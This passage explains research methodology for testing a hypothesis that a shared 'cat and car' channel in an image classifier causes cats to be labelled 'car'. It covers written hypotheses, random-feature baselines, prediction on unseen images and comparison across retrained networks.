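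Before testing begins, a written hypothesis should specify the feature, the kind of error, the intervention and the result that would count as failure. For the shared channel, the hypothesis might be that removing the car response will correct at least half of the cats labelled "car" and change at most 5% of correct answers. The photographs that suggested the hypothesis can't be used to test it.

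Readers need to know how many cases were examined, including the photographs, channels, layers and methods tried without success, and why the case shown was chosen. Without the counts, they can't tell three successes in three trials from three in ten.

A traced feature should be compared with random features and untrained networks. Suppose it corrects more errors than all but 2 of 99 random features. Using the formula for random networks, *p* is 3/100, or 0.03. If the investigator picked the traced feature as the best of 500, each comparison should also use the best of 500 random features, or the test will be too easy. Running the method on an untrained network can show whether it would have found an equally convincing "cat and car" channel without training, although such a network has no meaningful errors to correct. Planted faults are also useful because their causes are known.

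Researchers can test the hypothesis by predicting errors on unseen images. For example, before running the classifier, they could choose 100 new photographs of cats that should excite the channel's car response and 100 similar ones that should not. If the classifier labels 40 in the first group and 5 in the second as "car", the hypothesis has some predictive power. The error rate for images like those in the first group is then probably between 30% and 50%, a much tighter estimate than a few striking pictures can give.

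**Repeat on another training run.** Channel 55 in a retrained network will have nothing to do with the old channel 55, so the investigator has to look for a match by comparing responses to the same images. Olah and colleagues warn that a high correlation can mislead here, since a detector for fur and one for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures. Picking the best match is also another selection, and needs its own fresh images. The result can then narrow down the cause:

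| In the retrained network | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The error and the shared channel both return | Entanglement may be the cause, but the training data could have produced both |
| Only the error returns | The error doesn't need this shared channel |
| Only the shared channel returns | Sharing isn't enough to cause the error |
| Neither returns | The case may be a quirk of the first run, and still fits entanglement |

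Retraining the network once from new random weights can't settle whether the shared channel causes the error, but retraining it 20 times might. If the network labels cats as "car" in 9 of the 10 runs where the two features share a channel and in 2 of the 10 where they don't, the sharing is a likely cause. The random starting weights would have split the runs into two groups, much like random assignment in an experiment, but they could also have affected the error in some other way.
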